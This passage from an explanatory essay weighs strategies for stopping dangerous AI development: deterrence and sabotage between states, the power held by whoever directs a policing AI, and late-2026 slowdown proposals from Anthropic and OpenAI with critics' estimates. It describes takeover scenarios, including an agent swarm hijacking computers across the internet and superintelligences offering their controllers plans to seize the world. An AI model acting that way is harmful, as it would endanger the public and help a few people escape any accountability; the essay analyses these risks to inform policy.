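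Its weakest point is that a government may not know when to act. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better training method, and a dangerous project may look ordinary until late in its development. Training runs also fail without sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for saboteurs, but it could also lead a government to blame a rival for an accident.

Carlsmith also points out that better computer security can reduce stability, because the milder forms of MAIM depend on countries being able to hack each other's projects. If aligned AIs made the world's software secure, governments might have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles. The number of targets would also grow, and a government that can threaten five huge data centres could hardly bomb a thousand buildings in dozens of countries.

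### Who controls the police

An AI that can stop everyone else from building dangerous AI gives enormous power to whoever directs it. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies align their AIs, a tiny group or one person may control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer them various plans, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Alignment doesn't prevent this, because an aligned AI would help its overseers stay in power.

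Leaving many builders free is also risky, and the risk accumulates. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the people controlling a dominant AI establish a permanent tyranny, and a 5 percent chance each year that free builders cause an equally permanent disaster. The total risk from free builders exceeds the risk of tyranny after a little over two years and reaches 40 percent after ten. But the risk of tyranny may also accumulate, because each new leader who controls the AI could abuse it. If each had a 10 percent chance of doing so, the total risk would reach 41 percent after five leaders.

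People can reduce the danger of tyranny by limiting what the policing AI may do. An AI that inspects large data centres and needs the consent of several governments to shut one down is much less dangerous than one that may search any computer and act alone. This limit is practical only while building a dangerous AI requires a large data centre. Once a small company can train one, the policing AI must either watch nearly everyone or miss some of the people building dangerous AIs. Herd mentions a proposal to use encryption so that AIs could monitor everyone without destroying privacy, but he doesn't know whether it is possible.

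Enforcement by a coalition therefore looks like the best of these options, but it is most likely to work early, while there are few places to inspect. Deterrence could support it by giving countries a reason to accept inspections. A pivotal act would concentrate power most and leave the least room for correcting a mistake, so it makes sense only for someone who is almost certain that everything else will fail.

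### The proposals of late 2026

Leading companies have begun to propose slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Carlsmith's sweet spot rests on similar reasoning.

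Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, adds proposals for legislation and announces that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects.

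He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time each measure would gain. The figures are medians from a model with very uncertain results, and the waiting-period figures assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

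| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race, so a company can give up a large part of its lead while giving the world very little extra time.

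Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it should stop. Even if reaching the most dangerous level took six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each would add up to only 84 days.

OpenAI's proposal would limit capability. Faisal reports that the limits could loosen as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on measured capability would not need tightening every year as algorithms improve. But someone would have to test every model,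 including those their builders keep secret. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, commented on OpenAI's post that it was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Neither company has given up building more capable AI. Amodei writes that his strategy does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and that Anthropic wants to set an example that others will copy. But he also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, and expects AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race. A company can set a good example without being in the lead, as Amodei partly concedes.

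Who joins a slowdown matters as much as how long it lasts. A company that waits 60 to 90 days alone could lose most of its lead over its American rivals, and a less careful company might then reach the next dangerous ability first. If all the American companies wait together, none falls behind the others, but they lose part of their lead over China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a careful developer can't make the risk very small just by staying ahead, because no company's lead is that long.
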